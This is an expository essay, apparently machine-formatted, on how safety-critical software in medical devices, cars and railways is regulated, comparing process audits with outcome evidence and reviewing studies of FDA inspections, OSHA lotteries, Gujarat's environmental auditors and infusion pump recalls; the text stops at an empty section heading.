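# Process Audits and Outcome Evidence in the Regulation of Safety-Critical Software

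## Process rules, outcome evidence and how software fails

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It controls the dose from a radiotherapy machine, the throttle of a car and the signals along a railway line. Regulators can tell the maker how to work, requiring it to write down the requirements, review the design, test the code and keep records to show an inspector. Or they can set a limit on harm, such as a number of crashes per million miles, and leave the method to the maker. Most rules for software in medical devices, cars and trains take the first approach. Engineers and regulators have argued for many years over whether such rules prevent injuries or mainly produce documents, and the argument starts from how software fails.

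### Why software invites rules about method

A brake disc fails because of a flaw in its metal or because it wears out. Since the 1920s factories have dealt with flaws through statistical quality control, in which inspectors measure a sample of discs and infer the quality of the rest. This works because the discs differ slightly from one another, so a sample shows how much they vary, and because physical behaviour is mostly smooth. A disc that holds at 200 degrees and at 300 will almost certainly hold at 250.

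Every copy of a program is identical, so a thousand copies contain the same mistakes, and running a test on all of them reveals no more than running it on one. Software also does not wear out. A design mistake is present from the day of release and causes a failure when some combination of inputs triggers it. A program can give the right answer for inputs of 200 and 300 and still crash at 250.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), written by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, explains that sampling a maker's other programs seldom helps an inspector judge a new one, because firms rarely build the same program twice. The committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but judged the correlation too weak to count as evidence that a given product is dependable.

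The committee attributes only a tiny proportion of failures to bugs in the narrow sense, where the code departs from its specification. It attributes the largest group to errors in working out what the software should do, and the next largest to poor design of the way people operate it. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy wind. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both the left and the right landing gear were compressed. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, overran the runway and hit an embankment, and one of the pilots died. The software had met its specification, which wrongly assumed that an aircraft on the ground would have both landing gear compressed.

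A regulator who wants assurance before a product goes on sale therefore cannot easily get it by sampling the product. The development work is easier to inspect, including who analysed the hazards, who reviewed the requirements and which tests the team ran. Since the faults are human mistakes, it is also natural to regulate the activities in which people make or catch them.

### Terms and standards

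| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process rule | A legal or contractual duty to follow a method, keep records or run a management system, whatever the result | A device maker must review and record every change to its software |
| Outcome rule | A duty to achieve, or stay below, a measured result | A fleet operator must keep injury crashes under a set number per million miles |
| Process audit | An inspection of whether an organisation followed the required method and kept the required records | An inspector picks ten software changes and asks for the signed review of each |
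| Outcome evidence | Data on what the product did in use | Hospitals' reports of infusion pumps that gave a wrong dose |
| Integrity level | A grade that sets how strict the development method must be, according to the hazard | ASIL D, the strictest of the four grades for car electronics |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | A supplier's argument, with hazard analysis and test results, that its signalling will keep trains apart on a given line |
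| Independent safety assessor | An outside body that reviews a developer's safety case or conformity with a standard | An engineering firm that checks the signalling supplier's argument |
| Conformity assessment | The procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before sale | A European review of an implant maker's technical file before the CE mark goes on |

Each of the three industries has its own software standard. The medical device standard, IEC 62304, covers planning, requirements, architecture, unit and system testing, release, maintenance and configuration management. It sorts software into classes A, B and C by the injury a failure could cause, and class C has the strictest requirements. The car standard is ISO 26262. Developers first rate each hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. These ratings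 determine an ASIL (automotive safety integrity level) from A to D, which sets how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test the software. Railways used EN 50128 and, since 2023, its successor EN 50716. Both grade software by SIL (safety integrity level), with 4 the strictest, list techniques suited to each level, and require some separation between the people who write the software and those who check it.

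These standards all mostly demand activities and documents. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, make this point about DO-178C, the equivalent standard for aircraft, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, which came out of a 2014 workshop on whether such standards work. None of DO-178C's objectives directly measures what the software contributes to safety, or even whether the code is correct. Each concerns something an assessor can check, such as whether the team reviewed its requirements. Developers can usually satisfy a requirement by another method if the certifier agrees, so two firms can conform to the same standard with quite different "recipes", as the researchers call them.

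### The chain from rule to harm

A process rule prevents injuries only if auditors check compliance, developers change what they do, the changed practice leaves fewer faults in the product, and fewer faults lead to less harm.

A process rule may be too vague to audit consistently. Graydon and Holloway mention anecdotes about lenient assessors and propose asking assessors whether they interpret the same requirement in the same way. If they do not, two certificates to the same standard may represent different amounts of checking. A rule can also be clear but out of date. A ban on most backward jumps may once have prevented errors in assembly language, the low-level notation early programmers used, but it makes no sense in most modern languages.

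Passing the audit may not require any change in the work. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to analyse how the chemicals flow through their plants and to write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm need not carry it out, and the public cannot read it. An audit may also change nothing because a careful developer already does everything the rule requires. Several people at the 2014 workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

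Changing how software is developed may not remove faults. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178 requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself, a criterion known as modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Meeting it is laborious, and experts disagree about how much it achieves. Graydon and Holloway found little public data that could settle the disagreement.

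Fewer faults may not mean less harm, because correct software can still be dangerous, as in the Warsaw accident. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket worked dependably there but failed catastrophically when engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its operating conditions no longer held. A standard can also leave out the decision that matters most. ISO 26262 governs how a manufacturer builds an electronic stability control system but not whether it fits one, and that choice might affect safety more.

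Rules can also do good in ways outside the chain. The effort of conforming may keep incompetent firms out of the market or teach newcomers good habits. An assessor who can withhold a certificate can insist on a safer design, even where the standard itself is poor. The National Research Council thought that much of the benefit of DO-178B, the earlier edition of the aircraft standard, might come from the safety culture it induces. These indirect benefits make it harder to judge a standard by its parts, or to infer the value of any particular requirement from a good industry record. Careful people may also be responsible for both the conformity and the safety. Few researchers have measured the links directly.

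### What a run without failures can prove

Outcome evidence bypasses most of the chain because it starts with the harm, but gathering enough of it requires a lot of use. Engineers measure this use, which they call *exposure*, in units such as miles, hours, patients or queries, and divide the number of harms by it to get a rate.

Suppose a product has an unknown chance *p* of failing on each use, and that uses are independent of one another. The chance that it survives one use is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it survives *n* uses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An observer who has seen *n* uses and no failure wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention picks the value at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

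(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three states that with no failures in *n* units of use, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If a hospital uses a new pump on 300 patients without a failure, the limit is 3/300, or 1%, so the record is still compatible with a pump that fails for one patient in a hundred. With one failure, the limit would be about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%.

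For ordinary software, the randomness comes from the situations the program meets, since the same inputs in the same state normally produce the same response. The formula therefore holds only if the trial contains the same mix of situations as later use. It also requires the product to stay the same. The National Research Council treats a modified system as a new one because a local change can disrupt unchanged parts, so on a strict reading every update resets *n* to zero.

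The committee illustrates a safety target with a protection system for an industrial plant that may fail no more than once in a thousand demands, assuming the plant calls on it at most ten times a year. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 3,000 demands without a failure, or 300 years at ten demands a year. Simulating the demands is quicker, but the result then depends on how well the simulation matches the plant. Targets for railway signals are far stricter.

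Outcome evidence remains useful where harm is common or the software is heavily used. Identical copies share the same mistakes, so their operating experience can be combined. A thousand installations of the same unmodified protection system, in similar plants, would provide the 3,000 demands in under four months, but the plants would already depend on the system by then.

### The case for process and the case for direct evidence

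Coglianese and Lazer make a careful argument for rules about management. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and a regulator can intervene at any stage. *Technology-based* rules prescribe equipment or steps. *Performance-based* rules require a result, and are outcome rules in the sense used above. *Management-based regulation* uses process rules that require a firm to plan, document and review how it controls risk, but let it choose the controls.

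In their framework, regulators can require a particular result if results are easy to measure. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, regulators can work out a good method once and prescribe it to everyone. Management-based rules have the strongest case when results are hard to measure and firms differ, because firms know far more about their own risks than inspectors do.

American meat inspection moved in this direction in 1996. Inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, a poor way to find microbes. The new rules made each plant list its hazards, identify the points in production where it could control them, set and monitor a limit at each point, and record what it did when a limit was not met. Government inspectors may read the plan and all the records and take their own samples, so the regime combines process audits with some checks of the product.

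Rare harm can meet one of the two conditions by making measurement difficult, as the 300-year wait suggests. Software usually meets the other condition too, because products differ widely and change often. In 2025 Coglianese and Crum applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that AI's uses are too varied for one fixed design rule or one uniform performance test, but accept that a narrow product such as an AI-assisted brake should still pass the ordinary test for brakes. They cite falls in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness under management rules in other fields.

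Advocates of this approach acknowledge that planning does not guarantee results. Coglianese and Lazer call its benefits only potential, because a firm will probably not carry out a costly plan for the public's sake unless the regulator can ensure that it does. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight firms may "go through the motions". They recommend audits by regulators or other outsiders, so the approach depends a good deal on the quality of those audits.

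In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, describes how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and environmental protection in Britain and North America from the early 1980s. He traces the growth to political demands for accountability. Auditors can seldom observe quality itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling quality, and organisations learn to produce what auditors can examine. Power describes two ways this goes wrong. In *decoupling*, a compliance office supplies the paperwork while everyone else works as before. In *colonisation*, the auditable goals displace the ones that mattered. Software audits carry the same risk, because an auditor can confirm in a minute that an engineer signed a requirements review, but it is much harder to establish whether the engineer thought hard about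 what landing gear does in a crosswind.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power 2024) addresses critics' complaints that Power's book relied heavily on Britain, tended to choose cases by their outcome, and lacked a mechanism to explain why auditing persists. The second complaint is the most serious here, because a collection of hollow audits shows that audits can become hollow but not how often they do. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power 2021) had already proposed a mechanism, treating the audit trail as a habit of work that shapes the people who keep it.

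The National Research Council committee doubted process rules on engineering grounds. It noted that some certification schemes require heavier procedures for higher integrity levels and imply that following them will produce a minuscule failure rate. The committee called claims of extraordinary dependability on that basis "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It wanted developers to bear the burden of proof by stating exactly which properties the system has, under which assumptions, and giving an argument with evidence for each. In its example, a radiation device must not harm people. The developer claims that the beam will never exceed a stated intensity, and the evidence is a mechanical interlock with extensive test results. Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, adds that such an argument stays credible even if the favoured development practices turn out not to work,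 because it does not rely on them.

"Direct evidence" in this sense still differs from outcome evidence, because it consists mainly of tests and analysis of the product before release, including mathematical proof where feasible. The committee thought that field trials would rarely justify high confidence, so it agreed with defenders of management rules that counting failures cannot certify a very safe system in advance. It also kept a place for process, since a disciplined method shows, for instance, that the version in use is the version the testers examined. The dispute is over whether records of good practice are enough. The committee answered that process is "not per se evidence of dependability". The Warsaw accident supports this view, because a reviewer could have challenged a specific claim that reverse thrust stays off only in the air, which a complete set of signed reviews would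 not have allowed.

The committee said that goal-based assurance will usually make a far stronger case than process-based assurance, but it also reported a pervasive lack of data on how well development methods work and on the benefits of certification, so the comparison rests on reasoning. It conceded that the goal-based approach needs skills that are in short supply, and that some systems may prove impossible to build to the required standard. Safety cases also need assessors who can find flaws in them. Two contributors to the 2014 workshop proposed investigating whether safety assessors have the education and skills to judge the arguments that some standards already require.

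## Studies that measured what inspections and process rules change

### Software standards

The dispute over process rules would be easier to settle if someone had compared products built to a standard with similar products built without one. Fenton and Neil, two researchers at City University in London, looked for such evidence in the 1990s. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards* (1998), they reported finding more than 250 software engineering standards. They counted a standard as effective if using it properly improves the finished software at a reasonable cost. A literature review and a few small studies of company standards gave them no evidence that any existing standard met that test. This did not surprise them, because software methods in general had little quantitative support. They were more worried that the way committees write standards would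 prevent anyone from ever finding out whether the standards work.

One study compared two British standards. Interim Defence Standard 00-55 set the Ministry of Defence's requirements for safety-critical software, and BS 4792 covers pushchairs. Requirements can concern the development process, resources such as staff and tools, or the product itself. A product requirement is *internal* if an assessor can check it by examining the product alone, and *external* if it concerns how the product performs in use.

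| Type of requirement | Defence Standard 00-55 (software) | BS 4792 (pushchairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 88 | 0 |
| Resource | 13 | 0 |
| Internal product | 14 | 17 |
| External product | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 115 | 28 |

An assessor can check all 28 pushchair requirements in BS 4792 objectively. Where the standard specifies an internal property, engineers already understand how that property affects safety. Fenton and Neil found no clear evidence of such a link for the typical software requirement. Pushchairs are an easy case, though, and Fenton and Neil accept that product standards depend on mature designs. They would keep process standards for novel or complex systems. Their comparison also concerns an early edition of 00-55. By 2014 the ministry had reissued it in a form that Graydon and Holloway cite as goal-based, with fewer constraints on the evidence a developer must supply.

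Vague wording is another obstacle. IEC 1508, the general standard for programmable safety systems that is now IEC 61508, required source code to be "readable, understandable, and testable", which an assessor can judge only by opinion. Fenton and Neil suggest replacements that anyone could check. The standard could require a report justifying each module's readability, at least one line of comment for every four of code, or a score of at least 3 out of 4 from a qualified reviewer who spends three hours on each module. Auditors would then agree, but they might still approve unsafe software, since nobody has shown that the comments or the scores reduce failures.

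The grading by integrity level has a similar gap. IEC 1508 highly recommends that an independent person validate software at SIL 1, the lowest grade, and that an independent organisation do so at SIL 4. Each SIL stands for a range of failure probabilities, so the advice amounts to a prediction that validation by an outside organisation makes the strictest range easier to reach. Fenton and Neil wanted standards to make such predictions explicit and ideally to base them on experience. They also proposed splitting the large standards into "ministandards", each covering one activity or document. They would count a ministandard as successful only if closer conformity brought greater benefits that justified the cost.

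Sixteen years later, the participants in Graydon and Holloway's workshop had still not agreed on what success would mean. They distinguished four senses in which a standard might "work". One is that it might limit uncertainty about a claim, such as that braking software never releases the brakes by itself. On this view, each requirement catches some of the faults the others miss. This sense matters most to a regulator deciding whether to allow a product on sale, but Graydon and Holloway judged current knowledge too limited to say whether any standard works in this way.

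A standard might also work by preventing particular mistakes that caused trouble in the past. This is easier to test. If a new edition adds a rule about software that responds too late, researchers can count late responses before and after, although they will learn little about new kinds of system. A standard might also have the indirect benefits described earlier, by making developers more competent or giving certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design. A standard could succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, so researchers have to state which one they are measuring.

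Graydon and Holloway are unconvinced by the common argument that aviation software's excellent safety record shows that standards work. Nobody has measured the correlation between conformity and safety, and even if there is one, careful developers may produce both. Measuring it would be hard because the worst failures are so rare that many applications see too little use to show how often they occur. Firms have also worked under several editions of each standard, and some assessors may be stricter than others. A standard that suited older systems may not suit ones with more complex processors, more network connections or more autonomy.

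Better evidence would need records that firms keep private because they fear that rivals will copy them or claimants will sue. The records may also not be comparable, since one firm may log every defect and another only those it finds after the first round of testing. Experiments can isolate a single technique, for instance by counting how many planted defects a reviewer finds, but professionals rarely volunteer and students may not resemble them. One participant, McDermid, proposed checking whether standards work better at higher integrity levels, which is close to Fenton and Neil's test.

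Dodd and Habli (2012), in *Safety certification of airborne software*, obtained industrial data from 58 software releases in nine aerospace projects. They used data collected throughout the software's lifecycle to predict whether a release would pass its certification audit. Such a forecast would help a firm decide when to call in the auditors, but it could be accurate whether or not the audit makes aircraft safer. None of these studies measures the harm that a software standard prevents. The nearest measurements come from inspections of medical device factories and from fields outside software.

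### Inspections that predict recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects medical device plants for compliance with its quality-system rules. Each inspection ends in one of three results: no action, voluntary action by the firm, or official action by the agency. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) examined whether these results predict later recalls, linking 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants from 2000 to 2006.

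The inspectors' findings were often about the firms' methods. The paper's online appendix reproduces some of these findings without the firms' details. One firm had changed its procedures for suppliers that refused an audit, but had not opened the corrective-action file that its own rules required. Another had left new information out of a safety assessment. A study of whether such findings predict recalls therefore tests part of the link between rules and harm.

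The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method common in medical statistics. The *hazard* of a recall is the rate at which recalls arrive at a given moment among the plants that could have one. The model writes it as

h(*t*) = h₀(*t*) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline h₀(*t*) can vary over time in any way. The *x* terms are facts about the plant, such as its latest inspection result, its recent recalls and the number of products it makes. At each recall, the model compares that plant with the others that could have had a recall at the same moment. They all share the same baseline, so it cancels out. The fitting procedure finds the β values that best explain why the recalls happened at those plants. In the original version of the model, a subject leaves the data after its event, which suits events such as death that happen only once. A plant can have many recalls, so a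 recurrent-event version keeps it in the data.

Inspection results were associated with later recalls. In the model, each unit of *x* multiplies the hazard by e^β. In one version in the online appendix, the coefficient for "no action" is −0.41 compared with official action. Since e^−0.41 is about 0.66, a plant with a clean result had a recall hazard about a third lower than a plant that faced official action. The coefficient for voluntary action is −0.27, so the hazard was about a quarter lower.

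Inspection results predicted recalls less well when the same investigator returned to a plant. In the model fitted to all observations, a clean result has a coefficient of −0.31, and each additional visit by the same investigator adds 0.16, so the difference disappears after about two more visits. Ball and colleagues also estimate that, whatever the inspection result, the recall hazard was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The third-visit estimate is based on fairly few cases, with 171 third visits in the data compared with 1,285 second visits.

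Siemsen attributes the pattern to familiarity between plant managers and a returning investigator, which may allow a plant to relax its standards. The same pattern would appear if the FDA sent the same investigator back to troubled plants, but the online appendix gives some evidence against this. A plant's recent recalls and previous inspection result did not predict whether the same investigator would return, although plants with high-risk products did tend to get the same one. The hazard also rose only when the investigator's visits were back to back. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, a returning investigator was associated with a lower hazard. Familiar investigators were about as likely as new ones to call for official action, so an agency that tracked only the number of serious findings would probably miss the problem.

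*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, estimates that rotating investigators could reduce recalls by about 100 a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. The release describes rotation as a solution "tested during the study", but the FDA did not rotate investigators for the study. The estimated reduction is a projection from the model, and it assumes that the link between repeat visits and recalls is causal and that changing the schedule would change nothing else.

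Inspections can also predict recalls without preventing them. The study compares one inspection result with another, so it cannot show how many recalls would have happened without inspections. An investigator may simply recognise a badly run plant that would have had the same recalls without a visit. Conversely, if an inspection led a plant to fix every fault, no recalls would follow, and the bad result would look like a false alarm.

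Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Ball told the trade publication Today's Medical Developments that the team preferred them to counts of violations because recalls are hard to manipulate, while a fall in violations may mean either a better plant or a laxer inspector. But nearly all medical recalls are voluntary, as Ball notes in *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up* in The Conversation, and managers have much discretion over them. A firm under a watchful inspector might recall more devices because it is being more careful. The model has no variable for whether a device contains software, so the findings apply to device plants in general.

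### Workplace inspections

To learn whether inspections prevent harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. Levine explained to a US House subcommittee in 2012 why simple comparisons mislead in workplace safety. Inspectors go where accidents have happened, so inspected workplaces often have more injuries than others. Injuries usually fall after a sudden rise anyway, so an inspection that follows an accident appears to work. Inspectors also insist on better records, which can raise the number of reported injuries even if the true number stays the same. In the late 1980s the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

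Levine, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave another example. Firms in one of OSHA's voluntary programmes have injury rates far below their industry's average, but a below-average rate is a condition of membership, so some firms would qualify by luck even if the programme's methods did nothing. Similarly, software certificates could appear more effective than they are if assessors favour firms that already have good records.

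Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms in the same industries and regions. They counted workers' compensation claims to avoid record-keeping problems in the firms' own injury logs. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower compensation costs, and the decline seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

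The US Department of Labor's reviewers called the study's design well conducted but non-experimental, and rated its causal evidence "moderate". Levine told the subcommittee that the team had analysed the inspections the way scientists analyse a clinical trial, but the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they built a comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited.

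A larger study by the same three researchers used a true lottery. It followed 13,251 workplaces with very high injury rates that federal OSHA entered in lotteries for inspection between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that selection cut serious injuries by 3% over four years, a result just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, where the estimated reduction was 4%. That estimate is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that were not selected within three years of the lottery.

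*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates a larger effect for OSHA's randomly allocated inspections. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Part of the difference probably comes from adjusting for later inspections of the comparison group. The paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected inspections to prevent the most.

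By the three estimates, an inspection prevents between 3% and 10% of injuries. The studies measure the effect of a visit under existing rules, not the effect of the rules themselves or the deterrent effect on firms that expect a visit. Levine argues that the studies still support the rules indirectly, because enforcing useless rules would not have reduced injuries.

The same result would be harder to obtain for software. A workplace inspector can see an unguarded machine and have it fixed that week, whereas a software auditor sees records of work that may not have removed a fault. Injuries in dangerous industries are also common enough for a study of 818 firms to detect a 9% fall. Signalling systems fail much less often, so researchers would need to observe far more use to detect a 9% fall in failures.

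### Planning rules

Rules that require a firm to plan how it will control its own risks resemble software standards more closely than ordinary workplace rules do. Coglianese and Crum cite two studies as evidence that such rules reduce risk. Bennear (2007) studied states that adopted pollution-prevention planning laws, as Massachusetts did, and linked them to lower toxic air pollution. Minor and Parrett (2017) studied food-safety planning, the kind of rule that the US government issued for meat plants in 1996. Foodborne illness fell after that rule was introduced.

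Neither result comes from random assignment. State legislatures chose whether to pass planning laws, and those that did may have had other policies or industries that were already cutting pollution. A fall in illness after a new rule may partly reflect changes in what people eat or how doctors report cases. Researchers can adjust for some of these factors but cannot rule them all out.

The mechanism may not carry over to software either. A factory that maps its chemicals may find that it can save money by wasting less solvent, so it has a reason to act on its plan even if the law does not require it. A developer who discovers a new hazard usually faces extra work and a later launch. Food plants can also monitor a reading such as cooking temperature all day. A software team can record that it held a design review but has no equivalent reading to show that the review worked.

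### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Process rules depend on auditors who report what they find. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential have had to commission a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits a year. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the work at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

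*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with a state pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, in which they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate. Near the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, without passing those results to the regulator.

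Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the colleges' repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

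Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at plants in the old system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of the effect depends on a few extreme readings at plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine. Truthful reports mattered partly because the regulator could penalize plants. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity at least once as a penalty, and the harshest penalties went to plants far over the limit.

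The experiment tested the new system as a package, so it cannot show which part produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay itself had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also expect the parts to depend on one another, because a higher fee without repeat measurements would still allow bribes, and repeat measurements would do less good if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

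Gujarat's old system already required some rotation through its three-year limit, but false reporting was still routine. Rotation may help at the FDA because its investigators work for the government, so familiarity is more likely to be a problem than payment. A developer that picks and pays its own assessor can still choose another lenient one if a rule makes it change assessors every few years.

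Random assignment and central payment could carry over to software assessors, and to auditors of AI systems, because they only concern who hires the auditor. Repeat measurement is harder to copy. In Gujarat a second team could sample the same chimney and compare readings, but there is no agreed instrument for judging whether a hazard analysis is complete. A regulator could give the same safety case to two assessors who do not know about each other and compare their verdicts. That would expose careless or lenient assessors, though two conscientious assessors could still overlook the same mistaken assumption.

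## Medical device software: approval files, recalls and AI devices

### One pump's software through the US system

An infusion pump delivers painkillers, insulin, nutrients or other fluids into a patient's body at a rate that a nurse sets on a keypad. Software reads the keys, controls the flow and sounds the alarms. The FDA's white paper *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) describes a pump with a fault called "key bounce", in which the software occasionally registered one key press as two. A nurse who entered 10 could get 100. US rules give several people a chance to catch a fault like this.

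Regulation starts with the maker's own quality management system. Under FDA regulations known as Part 820, a maker must follow a set of steps called design controls. It must write down what users need, turn those needs into specific requirements, review the design, and test that the design meets the requirements and that the finished device suits its users. Since 2 February 2026, most of the detail in Part 820 has come from ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, according to a footnote in its *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). An inspector can check that the maker held its reviews and ran its tests. But the records can be in order even if the software has a fault that no requirement covers, such as registering one key press more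 than once.

IEC 62304 adds detail for the software, which it sorts into three classes. Broadly, a failure of class A software cannot cause injury, a failure of class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and a failure of class C software could kill or seriously injure. Class A software needs written requirements and system tests. Class B adds an architecture and tests of how the parts work together, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit of code. Software that can deliver ten times the intended dose would normally fall into class C, unless separate hardware prevents the overdose. The keypad code would then have its own design document and tests, but the standard lets the developer decide what to test for. A developer who tests only new keypads may miss a bounce that develops as the switches wear.

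Before selling the pump, the maker sends the FDA a premarket file. Most pumps reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA guidance from 2023 recommends including a software description, a risk analysis, the requirements, test results and a list of known bugs in the file. It recommends fuller design and test documents where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. Reviewers can judge whether the maker identified the right hazards and whether the tests address them, but they depend on the maker's account. Pump software can exceed 100,000 lines of code, according to the FDA, so a file can only summarise it. The 510(k) route does not require a trial on patients.

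Once the pump is on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and doctors and nurses can report voluntarily. A nurse who sees 100 on the screen will probably assume a typing mistake, so nobody may report the key bounce, or the report may blame the nurse. If the maker traces the fault, it can recall the pump.

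A recall often means correcting a device in place. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* counted 523 recalls for software faults from 2002 to 2010. Of these, 428 mentioned a software upgrade, but only 258 gave instructions for it. The FDA classifies recalls by the risk the product poses. A Class I product has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. In Class II, any harm is likely to be temporary or the chance of serious harm is remote, and in Class III the product is unlikely to cause harm.

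### Infusion pumps and the request for safety cases

Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 adverse event reports about infusion pumps. More than 500 of them concerned deaths, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010). Firms carried out 87 pump recalls in the same period, including 14 in Class I and 70 in Class II. US hospitals and other healthcare settings had more than two million pumps in 2006, so there was roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps. A report does not establish that the pump caused the harm, and many failures may have gone unreported, so this ratio is not a failure rate.

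The problems affected many manufacturers and types of pump. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when something went wrong, and others gave false alarms. Software errors made some pumps deliver too much or too little fluid. Some screens did not make clear whether the nurse should enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, which could cause a wrong dose even if the code met its specification. The FDA concluded that many of the problems came from poor design and engineering. It had been dealing with them case by case, and they kept recurring.

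Pump makers were already working under design controls, so these rules had not been enough, though the reports cannot show how many other faults they had prevented. The FDA responded by requiring more and different evidence before sale. It told makers that they might need further risk assessments, recommended that they test pumps in the setting where people would use them, and warned that it might inspect a factory before clearing its pump. It also offered to check makers' source code with static analysis, which finds programming errors without running the program. With outside researchers, it developed a public safety model and reference specifications that any maker could adapt.

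The *Assurance Case Report* section of the FDA's guidance on pumps describes a safety case under another name. This is close to what the National Research Council committee had recommended three years earlier. If a maker claims that the pump delivers the rate the nurse entered, the evidence for the keypad might be thousands of test presses on new and worn keys. A reviewer who saw only tests on new keys could ask about the worn ones. The guidance is not binding, so makers can propose another way to show that a pump is safe.

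It is hard to tell whether pumps became safer. The FDA later said it had successfully carried out the initiative's planned actions, but that claim measures the agency's own activity, and the same account mentions persistent safety problems with pumps. In 2026, MedDeviceGuide, an industry website, still treated pump recalls as a current problem and noted that patient-safety organisations continued to list pump programming errors and alarms among the leading hazards.

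Simply comparing recalls before and after 2010 would not settle whether the new premarket evidence made pumps safer. The FDA was urging users to report problems and reminding manufacturers that they had to, so the counts could rise even as pumps improved. The new evidence also affects only new or modified pumps, while hospitals keep older ones in service for years. A useful study would compare pumps cleared before and after the change, at the same age and with the same amount of use, but the public recall data do not show how much pumps were used.

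### Software's share of recalls

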